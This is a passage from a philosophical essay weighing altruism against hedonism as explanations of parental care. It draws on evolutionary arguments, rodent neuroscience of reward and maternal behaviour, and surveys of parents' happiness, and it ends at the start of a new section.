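Other philosophers disagree about how far the critics have weakened the argument. In *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), Armin Schulz maintains that the original case is still compelling. He thinks some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and the rest are too weak to support everything Stich concludes. John Lemos thinks the evolutionary argument is not strong enough as it stands, but he also rejects hedonism because he thinks the experience machine refutes it. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, Schulz also describes an impasse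 in the debate over how egoistic motives could evolve to make people behave.

### Is egoism too hard to work out?

Schulz later developed a different argument for altruistic motives with Gualtiero Piccinini. In *The Ways of Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz (2018) ask how an animal could decide when to help, rather than whether a parent can rely on her feelings. Whether helping is advantageous depends on how closely related the other animal is, how likely it is to return the favour, and whether others punish those who don't help, among other things. An egoist who tried to work this out from her own interests each time would usually lack the information. They conclude that selection must have favoured shortcuts, such as a simple desire to help one's offspring when they are in need.

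Some shortcuts don't involve a desire. Many simple organisms help others automatically, and Piccinini and Schulz think that such help evolved first, so neither egoism nor altruism should be the default explanation. An automatic response is enough when the same action nearly always works, but human children need too many different things for that. A child with a fever, a child with a splinter and a child lost in a market all need help, and a parent has to think about what to do for each of them. It is therefore useful for her to have a standing desire to help that leaves the method open.

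Piccinini and Schulz expect an innate desire of this sort where the need is easy to recognise, helping takes little from the helper and the benefit is large, as with needy offspring. Where helping is advantageous in some generations but not in others, they expect people to learn whom to help from reward, which leads to the "non-classical" altruism described earlier. In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, they likewise argue that an animal need not learn a desire to help if the desire is reliably useful from one generation to the next. A mother's desire to comfort her baby could also be both innate and learned, if she is born with a tendency to form it and the pleasure of a calm baby then strengthens it.

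This is a good argument against egoism about helping strangers, where the return on a favour is very hard to predict, but it is less effective against hedonism about parents. A hedonistic mother only has to want to feel all right and expect to feel awful if her child comes to harm. This too is a shortcut, because she doesn't have to predict who will look after her in thirty years. If selection could give her a fixed desire to help her child, it could perhaps also give her a fixed expectation of feeling bad. Piccinini and Schulz say their argument is not conclusive.

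Parental care is an awkward case for their classification of desires by origin. Classical altruism can't come from a mechanism that evolved only to increase the helper's own reproduction, and a child's survival adds to the parent's reproductive success as well as allowing the child to reproduce. But they allow for mechanisms that evolved because both helper and recipient benefited, so parental care qualifies. The dispute with the hedonist doesn't depend on how parental care is classified.

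### What a hedonist now has to believe about parents

Sober and Wilson's argument makes one kind of hedonism hard to accept. On this view, parents look after their children because they have found that it makes them feel better, and would stop if they found that it didn't. Babies are helpless for years and often make their parents miserable, so ancestors motivated this way would have lost many children. The replies don't make this view more plausible. Stich's reply works by giving up the idea that parents can learn that caring for their children doesn't make them feel better.

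The remaining hedonist explanation is that parents expect to suffer if they neglect their children, and that they can't notice this expectation and no evidence can remove it. The examples of grammar and core beliefs show that people may have fixed states of roughly this kind, but not that parents have this particular one. An ultimate desire for the child's welfare would produce the same behaviour without such an expectation, and I think that makes the altruistic explanation somewhat more likely.

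Selection modifies existing traits, and the machinery for seeking rewards and avoiding harm is very old. If our ancestors already chose what to do by how they expected to feel, tying that expectation firmly to their children might have been an easier change than adding a new ultimate desire. But if Piccinini and Schulz are right that automatic helping came first, the ancestors of human parents may have looked after their young before they could pursue pleasure as a goal. A desire to help could then have developed directly from this automatic care. Sober and Wilson say only that they see no reason to think altruism was less available, and we don't know enough about our ancestors' minds to claim more.

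Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, has since questioned the whole approach because people's altruistic desires may not have an evolutionary explanation. If parents learn part of their concern for their children from the people around them, we can't find out what that part is like by asking which motive selection would have favoured.

The argument also does not count against Garson's reinforcement hedonism. A reinforcement hedonist can agree that a mother wants her son to be well for his own sake, but would add that she would eventually stop wanting it if it never again brought her pleasure. Whether that is true depends on how reward affects desires in the brain.

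## Liking, wanting and learning in the parental brain

Garson contrasts reinforcement hedonism with what he calls inferential hedonism, the traditional view that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe getting them will bring pleasure. On the reinforcement view, pleasure sustains an ultimate desire whether or not the person believes satisfying it will bring pleasure.

Suppose a father reads to his daughter every evening. If inferential hedonism is true, he wants her to enjoy the story because he expects her enjoyment to please him. If reinforcement hedonism is true, he may simply want her to enjoy it, and his pleasure when she laughs strengthens that desire without his thinking about it. If her enjoyment permanently stopped pleasing him, he would stop caring about it under either theory, but under the first he would do so because he no longer expected pleasure, and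 under the second because his desire had faded without reinforcement. Until it faded, that desire would be an ultimate desire for his daughter's welfare, so he would count as a psychological altruist.

People also want things for years without getting them, which looks like a problem for the theory. Garson answers that the pleasure of imagining a desire's satisfaction can sustain the desire. A parent who is away from her children for months may enjoy picturing the day she sees them again. This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nearly every lasting desire comes with occasional pleasant daydreams.

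Garson also explains why Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument doesn't apply to his view, reinforcement hedonism. Their argument compared parents who differ only in what they want. The disagreement between reinforcement hedonism and its rivals is about which mechanism sustains desires, and nobody knows how much energy each mechanism would use.

### Dickinson on what pleasure is for

Garson's main scientific support comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks that two systems control behaviour. One contains goals and beliefs about how to reach them. The other contains reflexes, habits and learned associations, and responds to bodily needs such as thirst. The first system can easily adopt goals that are bad for the body, so an animal needs a way to align its goals with its needs. Dickinson proposes that pleasure and pain do this by changing how much the animal values each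 goal.

In one of his experiments, Dickinson made a rat feel sick some hours after it drank sugar water. When the rat next had the chance, it sought out the sugar water again. This time it felt sick as soon as it tasted the drink, and it quickly lost interest. The rat's body had already linked the drink with sickness, but the rat kept seeking the drink until tasting it made the rat feel sick.

The rat had wanted sugar water, and the nausea changed that desire. Something similar could happen to a woman who expects to find her newborn dull. She might enjoy holding the baby more than she expected and come to care more about how the baby is doing, without concluding that babies are a good source of pleasure.

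An inferential hedonist can also explain the rat's behavior, by saying that the rat always wanted to feel good and has now learned that sugar water makes it feel bad. Garson accepts this point, which he credits to Chandra Sripada. He replies that Dickinson's theory supports at least one of the two hedonisms, and that there are other reasons to reject inferential hedonism. His case therefore depends on the experience machine and the evolutionary argument, and philosophers dispute both.

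Even if pleasure maintains some desires, another mechanism might too. Garson calls this probably the strongest objection to his view and admits that he has no argument against the existence of such a mechanism.

### Liking without wanting, and wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that enjoying something ("liking") and being drawn to it ("wanting") depend on partly different brain mechanisms. By "wanting" he means the pull that a thing, or a sign of it, has on an animal's attention and behaviour. This is simpler than a considered desire, such as a mother's desire that her son finish school.

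Rats can't report what they enjoy, so Berridge judges it from their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly to a sweet reward but showed no more sign of enjoying it. According to Garson's summary of the work, wanting depends on a dopamine pathway that starts in the midbrain, while liking depends on receptors for opioids and endocannabinoids, which are the brain's own versions of the active chemicals in opium and cannabis.

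In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salt, so their attraction to the lever could not have come from past pleasure in what it signalled. This counts against the view that all wanting grows out of enjoyment, though being drawn to a lever is very different from caring about a child.

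People can also want something more than they like it. Garson mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who seem to crave more L-DOPA, a drug the brain turns into dopamine, even though they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder and two co-authors conclude from such findings that hedonism is false. Garson is more cautious, because Berridge told him of no well-documented case in which someone strongly wanted a thing while believing it would bring no pleasure at all. He thinks only such a case would decisively refute inferential hedonism.

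This standard may be too generous to the hedonist. If a patient expects a little pleasure from a dose but craves it far more than other things he expects to enjoy as much, the expected pleasure doesn't explain why he craves it so strongly.

Dopamine may cause pleasure and learning separately, which poses a different threat to Garson's own view, reinforcement hedonism. Suppose that a daughter's laugh releases dopamine in her father's brain, which both pleases him and strengthens his desire that she be happy. If we could remove the pleasure without changing the dopamine, he would go on caring just as much. Garson says that finding such a common cause would undermine reinforcement hedonism, but that the evidence does not yet settle whether dopamine is one.

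Berridge's results suggest that, if dopamine contributes little to liking, it might strengthen a desire without any pleasure, which would be worse for Garson. Garson himself mentions Berridge's proposal that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, so that an addict wants the drug long after the enjoyment has faded. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine drives learning or mainly makes people want things more. So although it is reasonable to believe that pleasure helps sustain parental concern, it is much less reasonable to believe that only pleasure does.

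A mother with severe postnatal depression may get no pleasure from her baby for months and still want him to be well. Garson could reply that she takes some comfort in imagining better days, or that the desire would fade if the depression lasted longer. Either could be true, but he would have to say how long a desire can last without pleasure before such a case counts against his view.

### Is the reward what a parent wants?

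Even if we knew how reward worked in the brain, we would still have to decide whether it is what people want. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990) that what we ultimately want is an event in the brain's reward system, which occurs when things go well for us and which she identifies with pleasure. On her view, we want everything else because it leads to this event. One reason to take this view seriously is that rats will repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, even though they get no food, water or company by doing so.

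Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), also puts reward at the centre of desire but draws a different conclusion. On his theory, a father wants his daughter to be well for its own sake if his brain treats her being well as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that she is well adds to the signal that drives reward learning. He will usually also act to help her and feel pleased when she thrives, but only the link with learning makes his state a desire. The desire is about his daughter, not the signal, even though the signal is part of what it takes to have the desire.

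Morillo and Schroeder could agree about everything that happens in this father's brain. His daughter recovers from an illness, he sees that she is better, and the signal rises. Morillo says that he wanted the reward event, while Schroeder says that he wanted her to recover. To choose between them, we need to know what he would do if he could have only one. Suppose a surgeon offers him a choice between an electrode that will produce the reward event every day while his daughter stays ill and a cure for her with no electrode. If Morillo is right and the father understands the offer, we would expect him to take the electrode.

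We can't infer what he would choose from the rats at the lever. A rat doesn't know it has a reward system, and the stimulation may make the lever hard to resist without giving the rat any pleasure. Morillo also needs a reason to conclude that desires are about the event because it helps produce and maintain them. Without one, she is treating what sustains a desire as its aim.

Schroeder also faces a difficulty, because as an animal learns, its reward signals shift from the reward to whatever predicts it. A father's reward system may respond to the sound of his daughter's key in the door, but we wouldn't say he wants that sound for its own sake. Schroeder therefore has to separate what the brain treats as a reward from what merely predicts one. A hedonist will say the daughter's welfare is also only a predictor, and the father's pleasure is the real reward.

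### How hard a rat will work for a pup

The best evidence about reward and parental care comes from rats and mice. In 1964 Viemeister, Pierce and Tyler, in *Bar Press Behavior Reinforced by Pup Retrieval*, described a box with a nest at one end. A nursing rat could press a bar to enter another area, find a pup there and carry it back to the nest. The rats kept pressing the bar at high rates. W. E. Wilsoncroft followed in 1969 with *Babies by Bar-Press*.

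Lee et al. (1999), in *Mother rats bar-press for pups*, asked which brain areas this depends on. Before mating, they trained female rats to press a bar for Froot Loops until each rat had pressed 50 times within half an hour. After the rats had given birth, each press sent a pup down a gentle chute instead of a Froot Loop. Some of the rats had damage to one of three brain areas:

| Damaged area | Pressing for pups after birth | Care in the home cage |
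|---|---|---|
| Medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus | Reduced | Impaired |
| Lateral amygdala | Reduced | Impaired |
| Nucleus accumbens, a main target of the dopamine pathway | Not reduced | Impaired |

The last row is surprising, because neuroscientists often treat the accumbens as the centre of the reward system. Rats with damage there still worked for pups but looked after them less well. Other areas may have taken over after the damage, so the accumbens may still have a part in the reward. But a rat's readiness to work for a pup is clearly distinct from her care for it.

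An animal can care for pups even when they are a weaker reward for her. *Wired for motherhood* cites an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which nursing mice pressed a lever for pups at a much higher rate than virgin females did. Virgin females also look after pups, however.

We also can't tell from bar-pressing what the rat wants. In the 1964 experiment, she may have wanted the pup safe in the nest, the pup's warmth or smell, or the chance to carry something, any of which would make her press the bar.

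### Pups or cocaine

Mattson et al. (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, trained mother rats to associate one chamber with three pups and another with an injection of cocaine (10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight), then tested which chamber they preferred. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the pup chamber, while those tested on day 10 or day 16 preferred the cocaine chamber.

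Whether mothers prefer the chamber associated with pups or the one associated with cocaine depends on the day and the dose, so this work does not prove that babies are more rewarding than drugs, as people sometimes claim. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) chose a dose so that roughly equal numbers of mothers would prefer each chamber on day 8. Both chambers were empty when the mothers chose, so the test measured their attraction to a place rather than their enjoyment of a pup.

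Mothers who prefer the cocaine chamber at day 10 still give full maternal care. If care depended on how pups compare with other rewards, we would expect it to decline as the preference for pups did.

Pereira and Morrell separated preference from care more directly. They used a local anaesthetic to switch off small areas at the front of the brain for up to an hour. When they switched off the infralimbic cortex, seven of nine mothers preferred the cocaine chamber and none preferred the pup chamber. When they switched off the neighbouring prelimbic cortex, five of seven preferred the pup chamber and none the cocaine chamber.

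Pereira and Morrell then tested mothers with their own litters. None of the seven whose infralimbic cortex was switched off gathered all eight pups into the nest, and three didn't retrieve any. But switching it off did not weaken mothers' preference for a chamber where their pups had been over one with no reward. So that place could still attract a mother when she was in no state to look after her pups. Pereira and Morrell think the infralimbic cortex helps a mother put her pups ahead of other things, which is different from making pups attractive.

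### What happens when dopamine is missing

If dopamine draws a mother to her pups, losing it should stop her from retrieving them. *Mesotelencephalic dopamine system and reproductive behavior in the female rat* (1991) reports that nursing rats became persistently worse at retrieving pups after being injected with a toxin that kills dopamine cells in the midbrain, but they nursed, built nests and attacked intruders as before. Raclopride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, also reduced retrieval but not nursing. Rats given the toxin during pregnancy, rather than while nursing, seemed completely unresponsive to their pups, while those given it eight weeks before giving birth had no maternal problems.

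A mother rat that doesn't retrieve her pups may just have trouble moving. Silva et al. (2001), in *Effects of dopamine receptor antagonists on ongoing maternal behavior in rats*, found that haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, disrupted retrieval and nest-building but also made the rats less active. *Maternal motivation of lactating rats is disrupted by low dosages of haloperidol* partly addresses this problem. The experimenters fitted mothers with muzzles that stopped them from touching the pups with their mouths. Muzzled mothers normally keep pushing at their pups, but haloperidol reduced this pushing at doses too low to affect retrieval and licking in ordinary tests, which suggests that it weakened their drive to reach the pups.

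To retrieve a pup, the mother has to go after it, but when she nurses in the nest, the pups come to her and their suckling helps keep her crouched over them. Dopamine seems to matter most when she has to go to the pups. Nursing may still be pleasant for her without it, since liking can survive without dopamine. But if nursing can continue when the dopamine system is badly damaged, that system's reward signal can't motivate everything she does for her pups.

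Dopamine may also help a female learn to retrieve pups. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, review recent experiments with virgin female mice that were getting used to pups. Dopamine cells in the midbrain were most active when a mouse touched a pup, and this activity fell as she became better at retrieving. When researchers silenced the cells during contact, the mice retrieved less well in later tests.

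This is what we would expect if the cells signal a prediction error, which is a quantity that learning programs also use:

*prediction error* = *reward received* − *reward expected*.

Suppose a pup is worth 10 units to a mouse. At first she expects nothing, so the prediction error is 10. After many retrievals she expects 9, so the error is 1, although the pup is still worth 10. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* reports a sign of the opposite error in mother rats. When cues that usually signaled pups appeared but no pups came, a small area that restrains dopamine cells was more active.

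The falling dopamine signal is a problem for anyone who says that the mouse retrieves pups to get that signal, because she retrieves them more efficiently when each pup produces less of it. Morillo could avoid the problem by identifying her reward event with something other than dopamine, perhaps the brain activity underlying liking, but then findings about dopamine would no longer support her view.

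### The hypothalamic circuit for care

The dopamine system seems to make pups worth pursuing, but the medial preoptic area is the centre of the parental circuit. Jamieson and Kohl report that damage to this area stops mother rats from retrieving and grooming their pups and building nests, without any gross effect on their movement or senses. Researchers have since found the same in mice, marmosets and sheep.

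Some cells in the preoptic area make a chemical called galanin. Mice without these cells give less care, and when researchers activate the cells, male mice become less aggressive and both sexes groom pups more. Signals from the preoptic area reach the midbrain by separate routes, one of which triggers grooming and another retrieval. The area also connects with the dopamine system, and according to a long-standing theory, this connection makes pups attractive.

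Other cells oppose care. In both male and female mice, one group in a nearby region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis promotes attacks on pups. This group and a group in the preoptic area inhibit each other, so activity in one tends to silence the other. Hormones during pregnancy change the balance, and they also make the galanin cells respond more selectively to pups. Experience can have a similar effect without pregnancy, since a virgin female who spends enough time with pups will usually begin to look after them. (In humans too, hands-on care may change the brain, which bears on whether labour explains parental love.)

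These findings make inferential hedonism look unlikely for mice. When a researcher activates some of a male's cells and he stops attacking pups and starts grooming them, he hasn't learned anything new about what will give him pleasure. He may suddenly find the pups pleasant, but the change needn't involve pleasure at all, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that he has beliefs about his own feelings.

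Unpleasant feelings may also have a role. Jamieson and Kohl describe cells in the lateral habenula that respond to pups' distress calls, seem to carry something like a negative feeling, and are active while a female retrieves a pup. Damage to this area makes first-time mothers worse at retrieving. These findings fit Stich's current-pain hedonist, who helps because her child's trouble makes her feel bad. However, one of the pathways that carries this aversion weakens as virgin females learn to care for pups. If they retrieved pups only to end an unpleasant feeling, we would expect them to lose interest as the feeling faded, but they retrieve more reliably.

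The evidence on opioids is harder to interpret. In rats, morphine suppresses maternal behaviour and blocking opioid receptors increases nursing, even though opioids contribute to liking and so might be expected to encourage care. A hedonist could say that a mother on morphine already feels good and no longer needs her pups, and that a mother whose receptors are blocked nurses more to make up for the missing pleasure. But morphine may simply interfere with the cells that organise care. Jamieson and Kohl note that the hypothalamus has fewer of one kind of opioid receptor after birth, which would make sense if opioids interfered with care.

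Care can also change what a frightened animal does. A rat that can't escape a threat often freezes, which would leave a mother's young pups exposed. *Why mother rats protect their children* (Meyza and Knapska, 2017) discusses experiments showing that oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, acts in the amygdala to stop a mother from freezing, so that she can defend her pups at some risk to herself. A similar mechanism may explain the courage of Plutarch's hen. It could suppress one response to danger without making the fight any more pleasant.

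We should be careful about applying these findings to people. A human mother has a preoptic area too, but she can want her child to be happy in a country she will never visit. Researchers can't test a mouse for desires like that.

### What a scan of a parent can show

Researchers can't damage human parents' brains to study the effects, so they mostly scan parents while they look at pictures of babies or listen to them cry. Jamieson and Kohl summarise the results. Babies' faces and cries activate the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, and the midbrain area where the dopamine pathway begins. The response is often stronger when a mother sees her own baby rather than a stranger's, and it correlates with measures of her attachment to the baby. Areas in the middle of the frontal lobes also respond, especially to distress.

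Activity in a mother's reward areas does not establish that she feels pleasure, let alone that she looks after her baby for the sake of it, because these areas are also active when people want something, learn something or notice that something matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward area is active in 90% of cases where a mother feels pleasure at a picture and in 60% of cases where the picture holds her attention without pleasing her. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, seeing the activity should raise our confidence that she feels pleasure only from 50% to 60%.

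We know without brain scans that mothers often enjoy looking at their babies, but this pleasure doesn't show what they aim at. A hedonist expects a mother to feel it because pleasure is what she wanted, and Butler would expect the same pleasure in someone who wanted the baby to thrive. Both theories predict the reward activity seen in scans, so it gives us no reason to prefer either. The link between this activity and attachment doesn't help, because a mother who cares more about her baby for its own sake should also be more pleased to see it.

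The strength of the reward response is also a poor guide to what a mother will do. In 2008 Lane Strathearn and colleagues scanned 28 first-time mothers as they looked at happy, neutral and sad faces of their own babies and of babies they didn't know. Reward areas linked to dopamine responded especially strongly to a mother's own baby when it was happy. Yet a mother is more likely to get up for a sad baby than for a happy one. An inferential hedonist can say that she gets up for the pleasure of seeing her baby become happy, while an altruist can say that she gets up because the baby is sad. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it measured mothers' responses to faces without making them choose between their baby's happiness and their own.

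## Whether children make parents happier

Surveys and diaries are better evidence than brain scans of how parents feel over months and years, and researchers can use them to test one version of hedonism. Sober and Wilson argued that if parents wanted only pleasure and learned from experience, they should care less and less about children who brought them none. Parents who get little pleasure from their children but still look after them for twenty years would count against that version.

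Most researchers compare parents with people who have no children, which is only an indirect test of whether reward explains why parents care about their children. The comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to have a child. But a mother whose son is already four is choosing between looking after him and neglecting him, and the surveys don't measure how happy she would be if she neglected him.

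"Happiness" can also mean several things. Momentary feeling is how pleasant or unpleasant someone's current experience is, which is closest to what hedonists mean by pleasure. Life satisfaction is largely a judgment about how one's life is going as a whole, and meaning is the sense that one's life has a purpose. In *A Framework for Understanding Parental Well-Being* (2015), the philosopher William Lauinger borrows Daniel Haybron's example of a depressed artist who thinks her life is going well because feeling good doesn't matter much to her. A parent could feel bad and still think their life is going well for the same reason.

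### What recent surveys have found

In *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 5,556 people in ten countries, including China, Peru, Poland and the United Kingdom. The last column below shows the gap between parents and non-parents, adjusted for sex, age and relationship status, with its 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well).

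| | Parents | Non-parents | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, from 0 to 10 | 6.81 | 6.18 | 0.32 (−0.33 to 0.97) |
| Life satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.41 | 4.20 | 0.03 (−0.37 to 0.42) |
| Meaning in life | 4.57 | 4.09 | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.22) |

Only the gap in meaning was statistically significant. But the range for happiness runs from slightly worse to almost a point better, so parents may still be somewhat happier. The researchers also relied on people they could easily recruit, who may not be typical of their countries.

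The size of the gap in meaning is hard to judge. A gap of 0.90 is nearly as large as the typical spread between individuals, but the researchers call it small. When they analysed each country separately, it was significant only in Greece.

The sociologists Ansgar Hudde and Marita Jacob found the same pattern in a representative sample of more than 43,000 people in thirty European countries. The Institute for Family Studies' *Children give life meaning across all European countries* explains that they compared people aged 18 to 49 who had children under 18 at home with those who did not. According to the University of Cologne, where Hudde and Jacob work, parents had a greater sense of meaning than childless people but were not more satisfied with their lives. The German broadcaster DW adds that parents were often less satisfied, but that mothers and fathers of every nationality and social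 status reported more meaning.

Older parents are slightly more satisfied with their lives than older people without children. Pollmann-Schult (2025), in *Parenthood and life satisfaction in older age*, studied 114,513 people aged 60 and over in 32 European countries. Parents scored 0.078 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. By comparison, people living with a partner scored 0.36 points higher than those without one, and people struggling on their income scored 1.09 points lower than those who weren't. Pollmann-Schult adjusted for health and money, which may hide part of the benefit of having children, since adult children often help their parents with both.

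A few recent results are more favourable. *Well-being balance and lived experiences* reports higher overall well-being among parents than non-parents. The effect size was *d* = 0.35, which means a randomly chosen parent would score higher than a randomly chosen non-parent about 60% of the time. Hedrih (2026), in *Parents with two daughters report the highest levels of happiness*, describes a Chinese study that also linked parenthood to higher well-being. In that study, parents with exactly two daughters reported more happiness than parents with only sons.

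### How parents feel from hour to hour

In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues published a study of 909 working women in Texas, not all of them mothers. Using the day reconstruction method, the women recalled episodes from the previous day and rated how they had felt in each. Lauinger reports that child care ranked twelfth out of sixteen activities for positive feelings, ahead of computer use, housework, paid work and commuting. Only paid work brought more negative feelings.

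Yet when researchers ask people how much they enjoy various activities in general, time with children ranks highest. Kahneman and his colleagues think these general answers are less reliable than answers about specific occasions. A mother asked whether she enjoys her children thinks of the best moments and would be ashamed to say no, but she can admit without shame that they were a pain last night.

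In 2009 Mathew White and Paul Dolan asked people how pleasant and how rewarding each episode of their day was. People found watching television, resting and eating more pleasant than time with children, so a parent who chose each activity for its immediate pleasure would often choose television over time with their child. But people found all three less rewarding than time with children, and only work was significantly more rewarding.

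The psychologist Katherine Nelson and her colleagues reached more positive conclusions in 2013. Their first study used general questions and found that fathers were happier than childless men, while mothers were about as happy as childless women. In the second, they paged 329 American adults at random moments over a week and asked how they felt. Fathers did better than childless men on every measure, but mothers reported only marginally more positive emotion than childless women. In the third, parents recalled what they had done and felt during a day. On average, they felt more positive emotion while looking after their children than during the rest of the day. Saurabh Bhargava, Karim Kassam and George Loewenstein published what Lauinger calls a rather sharp critique in 2014, and Nelson and her colleagues replied.

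Nelson's third study and the Texas study may be more compatible than they seem, at least about positive feelings. Suppose a parent's positive feelings average 3 during eight hours of work, 3.2 during two hours of housework and 4.5 during three hours of relaxing. Her average for those thirteen hours is about 3.4. If looking after her children rates 3.8, it is better than her average for the rest of the day but worse than relaxing.

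In 2014, Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone analysed a very large Gallup survey of Americans and found that people with children at home reported having felt more joy and more stress the previous day than people without children at home. After adjusting for other circumstances, they found little difference in how the two groups rated their lives overall. If joy and stress both rise, a single happiness score may hardly change even though parents' days are very different from other people's.

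### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about who becomes a parent. Suppose that people with a partner score 7 for happiness and single people score 6, and that children make no difference. If 80% of parents and 50% of non-parents have a partner, parents will average 6.8 and non-parents 6.5. Someone who ignored relationship status would wrongly attribute the 0.3-point difference to children. Apostolou and colleagues found significant differences between parents and non-parents on everything they measured when they ignored relationship status. After they included it in the analysis, the difference in meaning was still significant, but the differences in happiness and life satisfaction were not.

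Deaton and Stone pointed out a different problem. People who want children tend to have them, and people who don't tend not to. Ana, for example, might score 8 for happiness with a child and 6 without, while Ben might score 6 with a child and 8 without. If Ana becomes a parent and Ben does not, both score 8, and a survey finds no gap even though the choice makes a two-point difference to each of them. So a hedonist can say that we should expect parents and non-parents to be equally happy in surveys if people choose what will please them.

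Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same people over time. *Parenthood and Women's Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context* summarises work by Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis in Britain and Germany. On average, well-being rose before a birth and during the first year, especially with a first child, and then returned to its earlier level. Older and more educated parents fared better.

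A study from Heidelberg University, described in Upworthy's *Studies show non-parents are happier than parents*, found that older parents were happier than childless people only if their children had left home. This seems natural because small children are exhausting, but Lauinger suspects parents may worry even more about grown-up children, whose problems with marriage, money or alcohol can be more serious. He cites a 2005 study by Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon, which found that parents whose children had left home were as depressed as childless people, and that parents with young children at home were more depressed.

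Money and public policy also affect how parents fare. Hudde and Jacob found that mothers of low socio-economic status in particular were less satisfied with their lives than childless women of the same status. They found the highest levels of satisfaction and meaning among parents in Northern Europe. In a comparison of 22 countries that Upworthy describes, parents were happier than non-parents in Norway, Hungary and Portugal, among others, while American parents were the furthest behind non-parents. The report on that comparison pointed to the high cost of child care in the United States.

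Public support isn't the whole explanation, though. Pollmann-Schult found that older parents had a larger advantage over childless people in countries where old people were poorer. The advantage was 0.156 points where economic vulnerability was high and 0.025 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was low. The advantage was also larger where more people saw having children as a duty to society. Parents in such places may benefit from their children's help, but childless people may also be unhappier because others disapprove of them.

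These differences are a problem for hedonists who think that parents' love depends on how much happiness they get from their children. If that were so, we should expect parents to love their children less where child care is expensive. It would be surprising if American parents loved their children less than Norwegian parents do, though happiness surveys don't measure love.

### The hedonist's replies

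A hedonist may say that people have children because they overestimate how much they will enjoy them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks most people are wrong about how much they enjoy their children, and that he would be wrong to trust his own conviction that his son has been one of his greatest joys. We can test whether people overestimate this enjoyment by asking them what they expect before a birth and how they feel for some years afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know in advance what having a child will be like for them, which would make mistakes common. Lauinger thinks she goes too far, since people can learn a good deal from their friends' children and from research on parents like themselves.

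Wrong predictions might explain why someone becomes a father, but they are a weaker explanation of why he still gets up at night for his child five years later, when he knows what being a parent is like. The hedonist would have to add that parents go on deceiving themselves, perhaps because they idealise parenthood to justify what they give up for it.

In a 2015 study of German parents, Margolis and Myrskylä found that people whose well-being fell further around the birth of their first child were less likely to have a second. This suggests that parents learn from experience, and that the pleasure they expect affects whether they want another baby. But parents who stop at one child may care about that child just as much as other parents care about theirs.

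Another reply is that rare joys outweigh the daily strain. About 90% of parents in a European survey called watching children grow up life's greatest joy, yet parents score no higher than non-parents for overall happiness. Apostolou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for this. They think a child's graduation, for example, makes parents very happy briefly, and the feeling then fades so that parents stay motivated to help with whatever comes next. Parents would remember such events well, but the events would be too rare to affect average happiness. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no data on the children's ages or achievements.

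This may explain what parents say, but it doesn't help a hedonist who thinks that parents come out ahead. Suppose parents feel 0.1 points worse than other people on an ordinary day. Over a year they lose about 36 points. A graduation that made them feel 3 points better for four days would give back 12, so they would need about three such events every year to break even. If the joys were that frequent or intense, a large enough study that sampled people's feelings at random moments should detect them. If they are too rare to affect the average, they don't outweigh the strain. (A scale that stops at 10 may record too little of an intense joy, so the hedonist has some room for manoeuvre.)

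Some good news about children may also affect parents for longer. *Children's Upward Educational Mobility as a Booster for Parents' Subjective Well-Being* (Schmitz and Hoffmann, 2025) used a European survey of older people to study whether parents are more satisfied with their lives when their children have gone further in education than the parents did. A lasting benefit would support the hedonist's case more than a brief one, but it should also appear in comparisons between older parents and non-parents, where the overall gap is very small.

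The hedonist's best reply is that parents look after their children to avoid guilt and dread, because once a child exists, neglecting it would feel worse than caring for it. Suppose a woman's happiness would be 7 if she had never had children, 6 if she had a son and cared for him, and 3 if she had a son and neglected him. Surveys of women like her would show that parents are less happy than non-parents, yet a mother who wanted only to feel as good as possible would still look after her son.

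Surveys can't test this reply, because they don't measure how a devoted parent would feel if she neglected her child. Comparing devoted parents with neglectful ones wouldn't show this, since a parent who neglects her child may feel little guilt because she cares little about him. Asking parents how guilty they would expect to feel wouldn't settle the question either, because a mother who loves her son for his own sake should also expect to feel terrible if she neglected him. To tell whether a parent acts for her child's sake or for the sake of her own later feelings, we need choices in which what is best for the child isn't what would make her feel best later, such as the choice that the parent afterwards forgets. The reply also prevents the hedonist from citing parents' happiness as evidence for his theory, since the theory would fit whether parents were happier or unhappier than other people.

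### What parents may gain besides pleasure

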